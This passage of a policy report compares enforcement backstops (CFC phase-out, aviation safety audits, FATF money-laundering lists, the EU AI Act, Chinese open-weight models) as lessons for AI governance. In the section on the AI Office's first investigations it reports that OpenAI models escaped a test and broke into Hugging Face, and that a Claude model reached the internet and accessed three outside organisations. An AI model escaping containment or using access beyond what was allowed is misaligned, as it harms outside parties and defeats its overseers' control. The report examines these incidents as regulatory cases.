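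A third explanation is that the phase-out was cheap. DuPont, an American company that made about a quarter of the world's CFCs, announced in 1988 that it would stop making them, and it expected to sell the substitutes. That year the US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that the protocol would cost the United States $21 billion and bring it about $3.6 trillion in benefits, mostly by preventing deaths from skin cancer. It estimated that the same cuts would bring $1.4 trillion in benefits, about 65 times the cost, even if no other country made them. The United States therefore had a good reason to act alone rather than free-ride.

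All three influences arrived within about five years, which makes it hard to separate their effects statistically. Different countries also seem to have responded to different influences, the United States to substitutes, China and India to money, and the exporting countries to trade bans. The Basel Convention on hazardous waste suggests that a trade ban isn't always enough. The convention also restricts trade with non-members, but the United States has never ratified it and continues to trade waste under separate agreements that it allows. Treaty designers still favor trade bans. For instance, *non party trade provisions in multilateral environmental agreements* suggests that negotiators of a plastics treaty consider banning imports of plastic from countries outside it.

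For AI, this record supports combining a trade restriction with help for countries that join. It provides little evidence about whether a trade restriction would get a superpower to comply if it expected to lose a great deal by doing so.

### Illegal CFCs and the factories in eastern China

Once CFCs became scarce in rich countries, smuggling them became profitable. In the mid-1990s, customs officers in Miami reportedly ranked CFCs second only to drugs among the port's contraband. Russia, a member, missed its 1996 deadline for ending production. Other members limited where it could export CFCs, and foreign donors paid to close its factories, which stopped production by the end of 2000.

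A larger violation came to light in 2018, when Stephen Montzka of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration and colleagues reported that annual emissions of CFC-11, a gas used to make insulating foam, had risen by about 13,000 tonnes, or 25 percent, since 2012. Countries had reported almost no production since 2006. The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, then found 18 Chinese foam companies that admitted using CFC-11, mainly because it was cheaper.

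In 2019 Matthew Rigby of the University of Bristol and colleagues traced 40 to 60 percent of the increase to eastern China, using air samples from stations in South Korea and Japan. The monitoring network covered too little of the world to locate the rest. China inspected factories and closed illegal production sites. By 2019 global emissions had fallen about 18,000 tonnes below their 2014–2018 average, and emissions from eastern China had returned to roughly their level before the increase.

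The trade bans couldn't help, because China was already a member. Other governments relied on scientists to detect the violation and on Beijing to stop it.

Like the CFC industry, frontier AI has few producers. Some large developers might support a strict standard if they could meet it more easily than their rivals, which is why DuPont came to support a CFC phase-out. But a factory that wants more CFC-11 has to buy or make it, whereas anyone can copy an open-weight model for almost nothing. Violations are also harder to detect in AI. Satellites and electricity records can reveal a large data centre, but they can't show whether the developer inside tested its model, and copying a model releases no gas that a distant station could measure.

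### Aviation: who may land

Under the 1944 Chicago Convention, each country licenses its own pilots and airlines, and other countries must accept those licences if they meet international minimum standards. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, writes the standards. Since 1999 it has audited how well its members enforce them.

The auditors examine the country's regulator rather than each airline. They ask several hundred questions about its laws, its staff, how it licenses airlines, and whether its inspectors follow up the problems they find. The country's score is the percentage of relevant questions it answers satisfactorily. ICAO issues a separate warning, called a significant safety concern, if a country lets an airline operate without meeting the minimum standards and doesn't correct the problem promptly.

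Countries can refuse to let an airline land, though the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) can't ground it. The United States began assessing foreign regulators in 1992, two years after a Colombian airliner ran out of fuel and crashed near New York. The EU published its first common list of banned airlines in 2006. Both use ICAO's findings, but in different ways.

| | United States | European Union |
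|---|---|---|
| What officials judge | The foreign regulator | One airline, or a regulator and all the airlines it licenses |
| Effect of failing | Airlines keep existing flights but can't add new ones or carry passengers under a US airline's flight number | Airlines can't fly to the EU |
| Way back | The regulator passes a new assessment | The regulator improves, or one airline proves it is safe |

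In June 2025 the EU list covered 169 airlines. Of these, 142 were on it because of weak oversight in their home countries and only five because of their own failings. The other 22 were Russian.

### How the Philippines lost its rating and got it back

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) downgraded the Philippines in January 2008. Philippine Airlines could keep flying to the United States, but it couldn't add flights or serve those routes with the new Boeing 777s it had ordered. In March the Philippines passed a law that replaced its aviation office with a new authority that had more control over its own budget.

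Passing the law didn't solve the problem. ICAO issued a significant safety concern in late 2009, and in March 2010 the EU banned every Philippine airline. None of them was flying to Europe at the time, so the ban only blocked routes they might have opened.

ICAO withdrew its concern in early 2013 after the new authority recertified airlines. The EU then let Philippine Airlines return in July 2013, and the airline began flights to London that November. The United States restored the country's rating in April 2014, the same month the EU cleared a second airline, Cebu Pacific. The remaining Philippine airlines came off the EU list in June 2015.

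The downgrade cost a large company money, which gave it a reason to want a better regulator, and the steps to reverse the downgrade were clear. The reform still took more than six years. The EU's approach also helped careful airlines, because Philippine Airlines could prove its own safety before its government had finished its reforms. An AI agreement that certified countries could make the same exception for careful developers.

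### Did the restrictions make flying safer?

Flying has become much safer, but it is hard to say how much the audits contributed. Arnold Barnett of MIT and Jan Reig Torra calculated in 2024 that one passenger died for every 13.7 million boardings in 2018–2022, compared with one for every 7.9 million in 2008–2017 and one for every 350,000 in 1968–1977. Most of this improvement came before the audits could have had much effect, and aircraft and warning systems improved throughout. The worst of their three groups of countries still had a death rate about 36 times that of the safest.

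Studying one country's reform is even harder because fatal accidents are rare. Suppose a country has 200,000 flights a year and two fatal accidents per million flights. It can expect two fatal accidents in five years. If a reform halves the risk, the expected number falls to one, but the chance of two or more is still 26 percent. Without any reform, the chance of one or none is 41 percent. Five years of accident records therefore can't show whether the reform worked. Audit scores are available sooner, but they measure whether a regulator follows the required procedures, not how many lives it saves.

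An AI agreement would face the same problem with even less data. If members wanted to prevent a catastrophe that might happen once in several decades, they would have to judge a country by its procedures and near misses.

Recognition of equivalence can also spread one regulator's mistake around the world, as it did with the Boeing 737 MAX. The FAA approved the design, and most other regulators relied on its judgement. Two of the planes then crashed, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, after faulty sensor data caused automated software to push their noses down. The crashes killed 346 people. The United States was among the last countries to ground the plane, although it had spent decades grading other countries' regulators. European officials then insisted on their own review before letting it fly again. Members of an AI agreement should likewise keep the right to test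 a model that another member has approved.

### An AI service can be refused, but a downloaded model doesn't have to land

An airliner needs a registration number, a flight plan, and permission to land at an airport that inspectors can visit. An AI service similarly often depends on local companies. But once people have downloaded an open-weight model, they need nothing more from the developer, so their country has no ongoing service to block.

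The aviation restrictions also work because the United States and the EU both participate, and few international airlines can ignore both markets. Enforcement does the EU little harm, since the airlines on its list are mostly small and European travellers hardly notice their absence. European businesses, however, would certainly miss American AI models.

### Money laundering: the grey and black lists

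Money laundering means disguising the origin of criminal profits. The G7 countries set up the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) in 1989 to write standards for preventing it, and FATF later added rules against financing terrorism. FATF has about 40 members, but more than 200 countries and territories have promised to follow its standards, most of them through regional bodies.

*Do Warnings Change Behavior?* (Lagarda and Verastegui, 2026) describes how experts from other countries evaluate each government. A team of about five people reviews the country's laws and usually spends ten working days there. At least 27 weeks later, FATF's members discuss and finalize the team's report. They update their public lists every February, June and October.

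Countries on the grey list have agreed to fix serious weaknesses by set dates (FATF, *grey list*, 2026). The black list is for high-risk countries that haven't done enough. FATF's *Jurisdictions under Increased Monitoring* (2026) named 22 grey-listed places in June 2026, including Kenya, Kuwait, Vietnam and the British Virgin Islands. FATF had just added Bosnia and Herzegovina and Iraq and removed Algeria and Namibia (New Zealand Department of Internal Affairs, *Jurisdictions under increased monitoring*, 2026). In October it removed Bulgaria, Ivory Coast, the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Monaco, and warned Vietnam about slow reforms (Ghosh and Strohecker, *FATF removes Bulgaria, Congo, Ivory Coast and Monaco from 'grey list'*, 2026).

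The three countries on FATF's black list are Iran, North Korea and Burma. FATF asks governments to take countermeasures against the first two, but only to apply extra checks to business with Burma (Newsroom America's *FATF Removes Four Countries From Increased Monitoring List* (2026)). FATF doesn't ask for extra checks on countries on the grey list. Any financial damage to them comes from banks, investors, and regulators who go beyond what FATF asks. For example, the Securities Commission of The Bahamas' *Financial Action Task Force Public Statement* (2026) encourages firms to take the grey list into account. EU banks must also apply extra checks to countries on the EU's own list.

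### How a listing becomes a cost

Banks care about the list because regulators punish them for serving the wrong customers. The political scientist Julia Morse said in a talk at the UCLA Burkle Center that fines for failures in money-laundering controls came to almost $2 billion in 2021. Standard Chartered once paid $1.1 billion for such failures and for breaking sanctions.

Suppose a large New York bank handles dollar payments for a small bank in a country that FATF has just put on the grey list.

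1. The New York bank updates the country's rating in its compliance software, which gives every payment from the small bank a higher risk score.
2. Staff stop more payments and ask who sent the money and why, so transfers take longer.
3. The New York bank compares the cost with its income from the account. If it earns $200,000 a year and checks used to cost $120,000, it made $80,000. If the listing raises the cost of checks to $220,000, it loses $20,000.
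4. It raises its fees or closes the account. The small bank's customers then pay more to import goods or receive money from relatives abroad.

A bank in a large economy might bring in $5 million a year, and the same extra checks would hardly matter. This kind of enforcement is therefore hardest on small and poor countries, whatever their level of crime.

### How much money leaves?

Measuring the damage is difficult because investors may avoid a country for the same weaknesses that put it on the list. In *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows*, an International Monetary Fund working paper, Kida and Paetzold (2021) tried to separate the effect of the listing from the effect of those weaknesses. They used data from 2000 to 2017 on 81 mostly emerging and developing countries, 28 of which had been on the list. They used a statistical method to select, from 2,842 possible control variables,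 those that predicted either capital inflows or a listing, and controlled for them when estimating the effect of the listing.

They found that inflows fell by 7.6 percent of GDP in the quarters around a listing, with a likely range of 4.6 to 10.5 percent. Direct investment, purchases of shares and bonds, and other flows such as bank loans each fell by about 3 to 4 percent of GDP. For a country with a quarterly GDP of $25 billion, a 7.6 percent fall would mean $1.9 billion less foreign money in each of those quarters. Some emerging economies suffered declines of similar size in the 2008 financial crisis.

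That estimate is probably too high. Quarters around a listing made up only 0.7 percent of the data, and the estimate falls to 4.8 percent when the comparison covers only one quarter on either side. Lagarda and Verastegui used more recent data and found a fall of 1.3 to 2.6 percent of quarterly GDP, or $325 to $650 million in the same example. They also checked for a sudden change at publication, since banks often update their software only then, and found a drop of 1.2 to 1.4 percentage points. The losses were concentrated in emerging and developing economies and in countries more open to trade.

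Other evidence is mixed. An earlier study that Kida and Paetzold cite found that countries received 7 to 10 percent fewer international payments after FATF put them on its grey list. Morse estimated that foreign bank lending fell by about 15 percent in a sample of 656 quarterly observations. In a sample of 2,680, the fall was only 2 or 3 percent and was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. One possible reason for a small effect is that banks can buy detailed reports on individual customers and consult many other lists, so they may learn little from FATF's.

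Most studies since 2016 suggest that a listing does some financial damage, but not consistently as much as governments fear. The threat may still work if finance ministers believe it. But a backstop that depends on exaggerated fear could weaken once governments see that a few listed countries have suffered little harm.

The damage also outlasts the listing. Lagarda and Verastegui found that countries regained only 40 to 70 percent of the lost inflows after they came off the list, perhaps because a bank that has closed an account has little reason to reopen it. This makes compliance less rewarding. A government can lift its own import ban, but FATF can't order banks to return to a country it has delisted.

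### Laws passed and laws enforced

The lists seem to have changed laws quickly. *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing* (Morse, 2019) argues that market pressure from the listings significantly increased the number of countries that made it a crime to finance terrorism. About 20 countries had strong laws against it in 2009, just before FATF introduced its current lists, and more than 100 had them by 2015.

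In the UCLA talk, Morse reported that listed countries were eight times more likely to adopt a strong law than unlisted countries. Nearly all listed countries had one within five years, compared with about a quarter of unlisted ones. Countries whose banks did a lot of business abroad moved fastest. The banks often lobbied for the law because they were losing business over their government's inaction.

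This is better evidence of legal change than the adoption figures for the minimum tax, because Morse compared listed countries with others over time. But FATF lists the countries with the weakest rules and gives each a plan for fixing them, so some of the effect may come from the plan and the technical advice rather than from the banks.

It is less clear whether the laws reduce crime. Governments can pass a law much more easily than they can make thousands of banks follow it. Nershi (2024), in *Estimating Money Launderings Costs*, notes that 96 percent of countries fully or largely comply with FATF's requirement to criminalize money laundering. Yet leaked records showed that Swiss bankers at HSBC had helped clients hide €180.6 billion from tax authorities. In experiments where researchers posed as suspicious customers, banks often failed to make the required checks, and those in wealthy countries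 were among the worst.

FATF has responded by evaluating results as well as laws, and the round of evaluations that began in late 2025 gives results more weight. But countries don't agree on how to measure success, since nobody knows how much money criminals launder. An AI agreement would be just as open to box-ticking, because a country could pass a model law and create a safety institute with no power to delay a release.

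### Who pays for the rules

Small countries complain that they have to build an expensive system for a problem they may hardly have. Morse gives the example of Fiji, which might reasonably have other priorities. Al-Jarani points out in *A War Developing Countries Cannot (Afford To) Win* that the rules on terrorist financing borrowed heavily from earlier laws against drug cartels and organised crime. A poor country must write such laws and train people to enforce them, or risk losing its links to foreign banks.

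Morse says Vanuatu and Nauru each went through a period when no foreign bank would do business there, and that Caribbean countries which once had four or five international banks may now have only one. The FATF lists contributed to this, but so did other banking rules that made small accounts less profitable. FATF has told banks to judge each customer's risk rather than abandon whole countries, but it has no power over their business decisions.

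The most powerful members face less pressure. No G7 country has been on the grey list since the list took its present form in 2010, although criminals also use American trusts and property to hide money. Morse notes that Germany adopted a comprehensive law on terrorist financing more slowly than some listed countries. An AI list that named small countries but never the United States or China would attract the same criticism and miss most of the risk.

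### Could private companies enforce an AI list?

An AI version would publish a list of countries that don't make their developers test dangerous models. Cloud providers, payment companies, insurers and large customers could then demand extra evidence from developers in those countries, or stop dealing with them. Members wouldn't need to agree on sanctions, and a list that only gives information would probably be easier to defend under trade law than an import ban.

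But banks act on FATF's list because they can be fined for ignoring the risk. Few companies face a comparable penalty for using an untested AI model. Members would have to create one, for example by making a hospital or a cloud provider liable for harm from a model whose developer hadn't met the standard. If the penalty were too harsh, companies might drop every developer from a listed country, including the careful ones, as banks have dropped honest customers.

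The banking system also gives enforcers repeated chances to act. Nearly every dollar payment abroad passes through a bank that wants to stay on good terms with American regulators, and a bank that misses one suspicious transfer may catch the next. A cloud provider also has repeated chances to act against a developer that rents its chips, but no company has that ability with people who run an open-weight model on their own computers.

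## The EU AI Act: duties for any developer that sells in Europe

The EU AI Act is the main working example of a market-access condition for AI. Since August 2025, any developer that starts offering a general-purpose model in the EU has had to document it and publish a summary of its training data. General-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, can do many different tasks. Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must also test them for serious risks. The same duties apply to developers in Paris, San Francisco and Hangzhou. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine developers that don't comply and require them to take a model off the European market.

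The Act applies whether or not the developer's own government regulates AI, so strictly it isn't a backstop. Its rules for models also have no procedure for recognizing another country's rules as equivalent, so an American developer that had passed a demanding US government test would have to give the Commission the same documents as one that hadn't.

### How the Act covers a company abroad

The Act can apply to a foreign company in two main ways, according to Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the law.

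- **Offering a model in the EU.** The duties on general-purpose models apply to any company that supplies one there commercially, even free of charge.
- **Producing output for use in the EU.** This applies to AI systems, the finished products that companies build from models. Suppose an American recruitment firm ranks job applicants on a server in Texas and sends the rankings to an employer in Munich. The Act covers the firm even if it has never offered its software in Europe.

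A developer outside the EU must also appoint a representative in the EU before it offers a general-purpose model there. The representative keeps the model's documentation for ten years and answers questions from the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules. If the representative has reason to think the developer is breaking the law, it must resign and tell the AI Office why. Developers of free, open-source models don't need a representative unless the model is powerful enough to count as a systemic risk.

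The representative gives officials a point of contact, but it may be a small firm that holds little besides the paperwork. If a developer has no assets in Europe, the Commission's main power over it is the threat to its European sales.

### The duties and the penalties

Every developer of a general-purpose model has four basic duties:

1. keep technical documentation on how it trained and tested the model;
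2. give companies that build on the model the information they need;
3. have a policy for complying with EU copyright law;
4. publish a summary of the training content.

Open-source developers are exempt from the first two unless their model poses a systemic risk.

Developers of models with systemic risk have four more duties. They must test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave; assess and reduce serious risks; report serious incidents; and protect the model and its computers against attack. The law presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must then notify the Commission within two weeks, and may argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold. DeepSeek-V3, for example, is below it, so the extra duties would apply only if the Commission designated it.

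The Commission can change the threshold itself, and the change takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member states' governments object within three months. This makes it easier to update the threshold as algorithms improve than it would be under a treaty that required every member to change its own law each time.

A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, explains how to meet the duties. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety chapter requires a written plan for judging when a model is too risky to release and sets deadlines for reporting incidents, such as five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. A developer that doesn't sign the code must show the Commission that it complies another way.

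The maximum fine is 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). For the hypothetical developer with revenue of $1 billion, that is $30 million, while its fixed compliance costs are $40 million a year. A single fine could therefore cost the developer less than compliance, but losing the European market would cost it much more.

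The procedural rules make that threat more credible. The European Commission's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026) lets officials demand access to a model's parameters, source code and hosting systems, including any access the company's own staff have. Officials can also make the company switch off logs that would reveal what the evaluators did. If there is an urgent risk of serious harm, the Commission can keep a model off the market on a provisional finding, before it opens a formal case.

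The Act requires the developer itself to provide access to its model, wherever it keeps the model, whereas the secondary rule sketched earlier might reach only a local sales office. The developer can still refuse, but it then risks a fine and the loss of its European customers.

### What applies now and what the EU postponed

| Date | Rules that begin to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Duties on new general-purpose models |
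| 2 August 2026 | The Commission's power to investigate and fine their developers; labels for chatbots and AI-generated content |
| 2 December 2026 | Ban on systems that generate sexual images of people without consent, or child sexual abuse material |
| 2 August 2027 | Duties on general-purpose models already on sale before August 2025 |
| 2 December 2027 | Rules for high-risk uses, such as hiring (previously August 2026) |
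| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI built into regulated products (previously August 2027) |

The two delays come from a package of amendments that took effect on 27 July 2026. *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council of the EU, 2026) attributes them to late technical standards and to national governments being slow to set up the bodies they needed. By March 2026, only eight member states had told the Commission which office would be the contact point for their regulators, according to 高's *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (2026).

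The amendments didn't postpone the duties on general-purpose models, which are the ones closest to a minimum standard for AI safety. They also gave the AI Office sole responsibility, with some exceptions, for systems whose maker also developed the underlying model, according to CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* (2026). A company such as OpenAI therefore deals mainly with one regulator for its own chatbot, instead of one in each of the 27 member states.

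### The first investigations

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers began. Mätzler, whose firm represents model developers in the EU, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the office has moved from a cooperative approach to expecting developers to have their paperwork ready. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, said the requests went to developers of the most advanced models around the world. She did not name the developers, so it is unclear whether any were Chinese.

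In July OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test and broken into Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. Anthropic said one of its Claude models had reached the internet during testing and gained access to three outside organisations. Both American companies voluntarily gave documents to the AI Office, which considered them insufficient and sent formal requests, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), which cites Euronews. The questions cover how many incidents there were, how they affected the EU and what the companies have changed since (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

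In September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). In early December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or in January. The Commission said it had only requested information and was assessing the replies (Stanciuc 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). It has used its power to question non-EU developers, but it has not announced a fine or removed a model from the market.

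The case may depend on the Act's exemption for research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. The exemption doesn't cover testing "in real world conditions". Some lawyers conclude that the incidents are outside the law because the models were still in testing.

The Commission could reply that the duty to assess systemic risks expressly includes risks from a model's development. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment. The Commission might also argue that a test is no longer a laboratory test once the model attacks real companies' computers. The developers could answer that they never meant to test the models on those computers. If the developers win, the Act will have little force during the period when a model may be least predictable.

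Staffing is another limit. The AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 people when enforcement began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). A panel of 60 outside experts advises the office. Uuk also describes an open letter in which three civil society groups complain that the most demanding duties rest on developers' own declarations and ask the EU to build the capacity to check them.

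### Who signed the code of practice

The code's first list of signatories, in August 2025, had about two dozen companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and France's Mistral. Google signed but warned that the Act and the code could slow AI development in Europe.

Elon Musk's xAI signed only the code's safety and security chapter and criticised the copyright rules as overreach. Meta refused to sign any of it. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said the code created legal uncertainty and went well beyond the Act. Meta still had to obey the Act but gave up the easiest way to show compliance.

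No Chinese developer was on the list. When Italy's privacy regulator questioned the Chinese developer DeepSeek in January 2025, the company replied that it didn't operate in Italy and that European law didn't apply to it. The regulator ordered it to stop processing Italians' data, and the app disappeared from Italian app stores. DeepSeek later cooperated with Italy's competition authority, which closed a separate case in January 2026 after the company agreed to warn users more clearly about false answers.

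Tencent instead excluded the EU from the licences for several of its Hunyuan models. Under Commission guidelines, if a developer has clearly excluded the EU, another company that builds the model into a product for sale there becomes responsible for the model. But a licence can't physically stop someone in the EU from downloading a model.

The signatures fit the idea that companies comply when they have European sales to protect. Most developers with large European businesses signed the code, although Meta is a big exception. But signing also takes little extra work for a company that already does most of what the code requires.

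### Products that arrived late

Several companies launched AI products in Europe months after they launched them elsewhere:

| Product | First launch | EU launch | Main legal concern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's Bard chatbot | March 2023 | July 2023 | Privacy |
| Meta AI assistant | September 2023 | March 2025 | Privacy |
| Apple Intelligence on iPhones | October 2024 | March 2025 | Competition law |
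| OpenAI's Sora video generator | December 2024 | February 2025 | Not specified |
| Live translation on Apple's AirPods | September 2025 | December 2025 | Competition law |

Meta also withheld some models. Its licences for the image-reading versions of Llama 3.2 (September 2024) and for Llama 4 (April 2025) gave no rights to companies based in the EU. Meta said this was because European regulation was unpredictable, and its main dispute at the time was over using Europeans' posts as training data.

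These delays show that a large company will sometimes do without European customers for a while. They are weak evidence about the effect of the AI Act, because most concern other laws and began before the Act's duties on models took effect. The leading American developers did not leave the European market when those duties began on 2 August 2025, and OpenAI released GPT-5 in Europe and elsewhere five days later.

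### Did the rules spread beyond Europe?

Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, named the Brussels effect in 2012. She argued that EU rules spread when five conditions hold:

- The EU market is too large for companies to give up.
- The EU has the expertise and powers to enforce its rules.
- It is willing to set stricter rules than other governments.
- The rules protect consumers who can't easily move elsewhere, unlike investors, who can move their money.
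- Companies find it cheaper or easier to follow one standard everywhere than to make a separate product for Europe.

The first condition holds only for companies that sell a lot in Europe. The second is doubtful while a few dozen people evaluate models from companies worth hundreds of billions of dollars. The third and fourth hold fairly well for AI. Whether the last holds depends on the duty.

In 2022 Charlotte Siegmann and Markus Anderljung applied the theory to the Commission's first draft of the Act. They predicted that companies would adopt parts of it worldwide and that other governments would copy parts of it. They thought worldwide adoption was especially likely among large American technology firms with systems in the Act's high-risk category. This can't be confirmed yet, because the EU has postponed the high-risk rules to December 2027 and August 2028.

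They also pointed out that it matters how early in development a company has to split its product in two. The duties on general-purpose models differ a good deal in this respect:

| Duty | Stage | Can a developer limit it to Europe? |
|---|---|---|
| Leave out works whose owners refuse to allow AI training | Training | Only with a separate training run |
| Protect the model's parameters | Training and after | Hardly, if one set of parameters serves every customer |
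| Test for dangerous abilities | Before and after release | It can skip models it won't sell in Europe, but results for a shared model hold everywhere |
| Publish a summary of training content | Release | No, since anyone can read it |
| Add filters to a chatbot's answers | Release | Easily |
| Report incidents to the AI Office | After release | Easily |

The copyright duty shows that a market-access condition can affect what developers do outside Europe. The Act's preamble says developers should comply with the duty wherever they train the model. If a company trains in Nevada on newspapers that have refused permission, it can't remove them from the finished model just before the European launch. It has to follow the rule from the start, train a second model, or stay out of Europe.

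By contrast, X limited a filter by country in January 2026. After users of xAI's Grok chatbot made sexualised pictures of real people, X said it would block such images where they were illegal, which didn't automatically protect people elsewhere. The episode contributed to the EU's new ban on systems that make such images.

The EU's influence on safety testing is hard to separate from what developers were already doing. Anthropic published its first safety framework in September 2023, OpenAI followed that December and Google DeepMind in May 2024, all before the EU's duties applied. The same month, 16 companies, including China's Zhipu AI, promised at a summit in Seoul to publish such frameworks. The code of practice adopted much of this practice. The Act may still matter if a developer wants to cut its testing to keep up with competitors, since doing so for a model on sale in Europe could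 now break the law.

Other governments have copied parts of the approach. South Korea's AI law, which took effect in January 2026, regulates high-impact uses, sets safety duties for very large models and requires big foreign companies to appoint a local representative. The US government, by contrast, has opposed most new regulation. The evidence so far suggests a modest Brussels effect. The most careful developers can use one set of safety tests worldwide, so they have little reason to make a separate European version. But companies apply many of the rules about finished products only in Europe.

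### Pressure from Washington

The Trump administration objected to European digital rules from the start. In February 2025 Vice President JD Vance criticised them at a summit in Paris, and the White House threatened, in a memorandum, to impose tariffs in response to foreign fines and regulations that it considered unfair to American companies. That spring the US mission to the EU sent the Commission a letter opposing the draft code of practice.

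In August 2025 President Trump threatened tariffs on countries with digital taxes or regulations, and limits on their access to American chips. Europe is exposed to both measures because it relies on the United States as an export market and as a supplier of AI hardware. In November Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the EU should reconsider its digital rules if it wanted lower steel and aluminium tariffs. In December, after the Commission fined X €120 million under a separate law on online platforms, the US trade representative named European companies that could face retaliation, including SAP, Spotify and Mistral. The State Department then barred Thierry Breton, a former commissioner who had promoted the EU's digital laws, from entering the United States.

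The Commission replied that its right to regulate was not up for negotiation, and it continued to investigate and fine American companies. But in November 2025, five days before Lutnick spoke, it had proposed postponing the high-risk AI rules. American pressure may have contributed, but European companies wanted a delay too. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 of them, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, had asked for a two-year pause that would also have covered the duties on general-purpose models. The EU postponed only the high-risk rules, for companies from every country.

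American AI developers therefore have no exemption like the one that US multinationals won from the global minimum tax. One likely reason is that the Act applies to business in the EU's own market, much like the domestic top-up taxes that survived the American campaign. The duties on models also cost the companies little compared with a 15 percent tax. A large fine, or an order to withdraw a leading American model, would test the EU's resolve much more.

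European officials still want an agreement with Washington. Uuk summarises a Financial Times report that the EU renewed its push for global AI rules after Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026. Virkkunen said the EU was pursuing the issue through the G7, the G20 and the United Nations, because incidents like the Hugging Face breach often cross borders.

### Development outside the Act

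The duties on general-purpose models start when a developer offers one in the EU. A company in California or Shenzhen can train a frontier model without any duties to the AI Office if it uses the model only for its own research or sells it only outside the EU. But the Act may still cover a product built on the model if people in the EU use the product's output. Systems that governments use exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes are also exempt.

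A model that nobody sells can still be dangerous. Thieves could steal it, or it could attack outside computers during a test, as happened in the summer of 2026. The Commission could question OpenAI and Anthropic partly because both companies sell models in Europe. If a laboratory with no European business had caused the same damage, a European victim could have gone to the police, but the AI Office would have had almost no leverage over the laboratory.

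American state laws cover some of this activity. California's frontier AI law, in force since January 2026, applies to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations. Its main duties apply to those that also have annual revenue above $500 million, which must publish a safety framework and send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risks from internal model use. New York's law takes effect in January 2027 and covers models that a company develops, deploys or operates at least partly in the state. A similar Illinois law takes effect at the same time and will require yearly independent audits from 2028.

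None of the three appears to exempt a company for being based abroad, so a large Chinese developer that served customers in these states could have to comply. But the thresholds exclude many foreign developers, and a state has little authority over a model that a company trains and uses entirely in another country.

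## Chinese open-weight models and the reach of import rules

Many companies outside China build products on open-weight models that Chinese developers let anyone download. Import rules are hard to apply to these models because no shipment passes through customs, the developer may earn nothing from the companies that use its model, and anyone with the file can copy it. Governments have mostly restricted particular apps and what their own staff can use, and have left private companies free to use the models.

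### Who uses the models, and why

On 20 November 2026 the Republican chairs of two committees in the US House of Representatives published a report on American companies' use of Chinese models. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the select committee on the Chinese Communist Party had collected documents from three companies. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) summarises what they found:

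- Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models. One handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls.
- DoorDash, a food delivery company, has deployed 25 families of Chinese models that each cost it at least $5,000 to run.
- Anysphere built Composer 2, the main model in its Cursor coding tool, on a model from Moonshot. The public learned this only after an independent developer identified the original.

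*US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the companies chose these models because they are cheap, effective and easy to customise. Airbnb and DoorDash said they had never paid a Chinese developer, so sales figures are a poor guide to how many companies use the models. Organisations elsewhere have also chosen them, including AI Singapore, a government-funded programme that switched to Qwen in 2025 as the base for a model of Southeast Asian languages.

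Independent data also show wide use. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) counts downloads from Hugging Face. *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (Yicai Global, 2026) and *Chinas Große Sprachmodelle bauen ihren Vorsprung bei der API-Nutzung aus* (陈, 2026) give figures from OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests to many models. OpenRouter counts tokens, the short pieces of text that a model processes.

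| Measure | Chinese models | American models |
|---|---|---|
| Downloads from November 2023 to March 2026 | 1.15 billion | 723 million |
| Tokens processed by OpenRouter's nine most-used models, 16–22 November 2026 | 111 trillion (six models) | 19 trillion (three models) |
| Leading model's share of OpenRouter spending on writing software | 10.1% (Kimi K3.1 Pro) | 22% (Claude Opus 5.5) |

Download counts are an imperfect measure of use, because a company can download a model once and run it for years, while an automated program may fetch the same file every day. About three-quarters of the downloads that Lambert and Brand track are of models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, far smaller than frontier models. OpenRouter's figures exclude models that companies run on their own servers or buy access to directly from developers. Chinese models seem to lead in cheap, high-volume work, while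 customers still pay more for American models on harder tasks.

### Is this another Huawei?

The House chairmen compare the models to equipment from Huawei and ZTE, two Chinese telecoms companies. Another House committee warned about that equipment in 2012, but small American phone companies kept buying it because it was affordable and worked. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove it. The chairmen fear that Chinese developers are giving models away to make foreign companies dependent on them. They point out that some newer licences already require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements.

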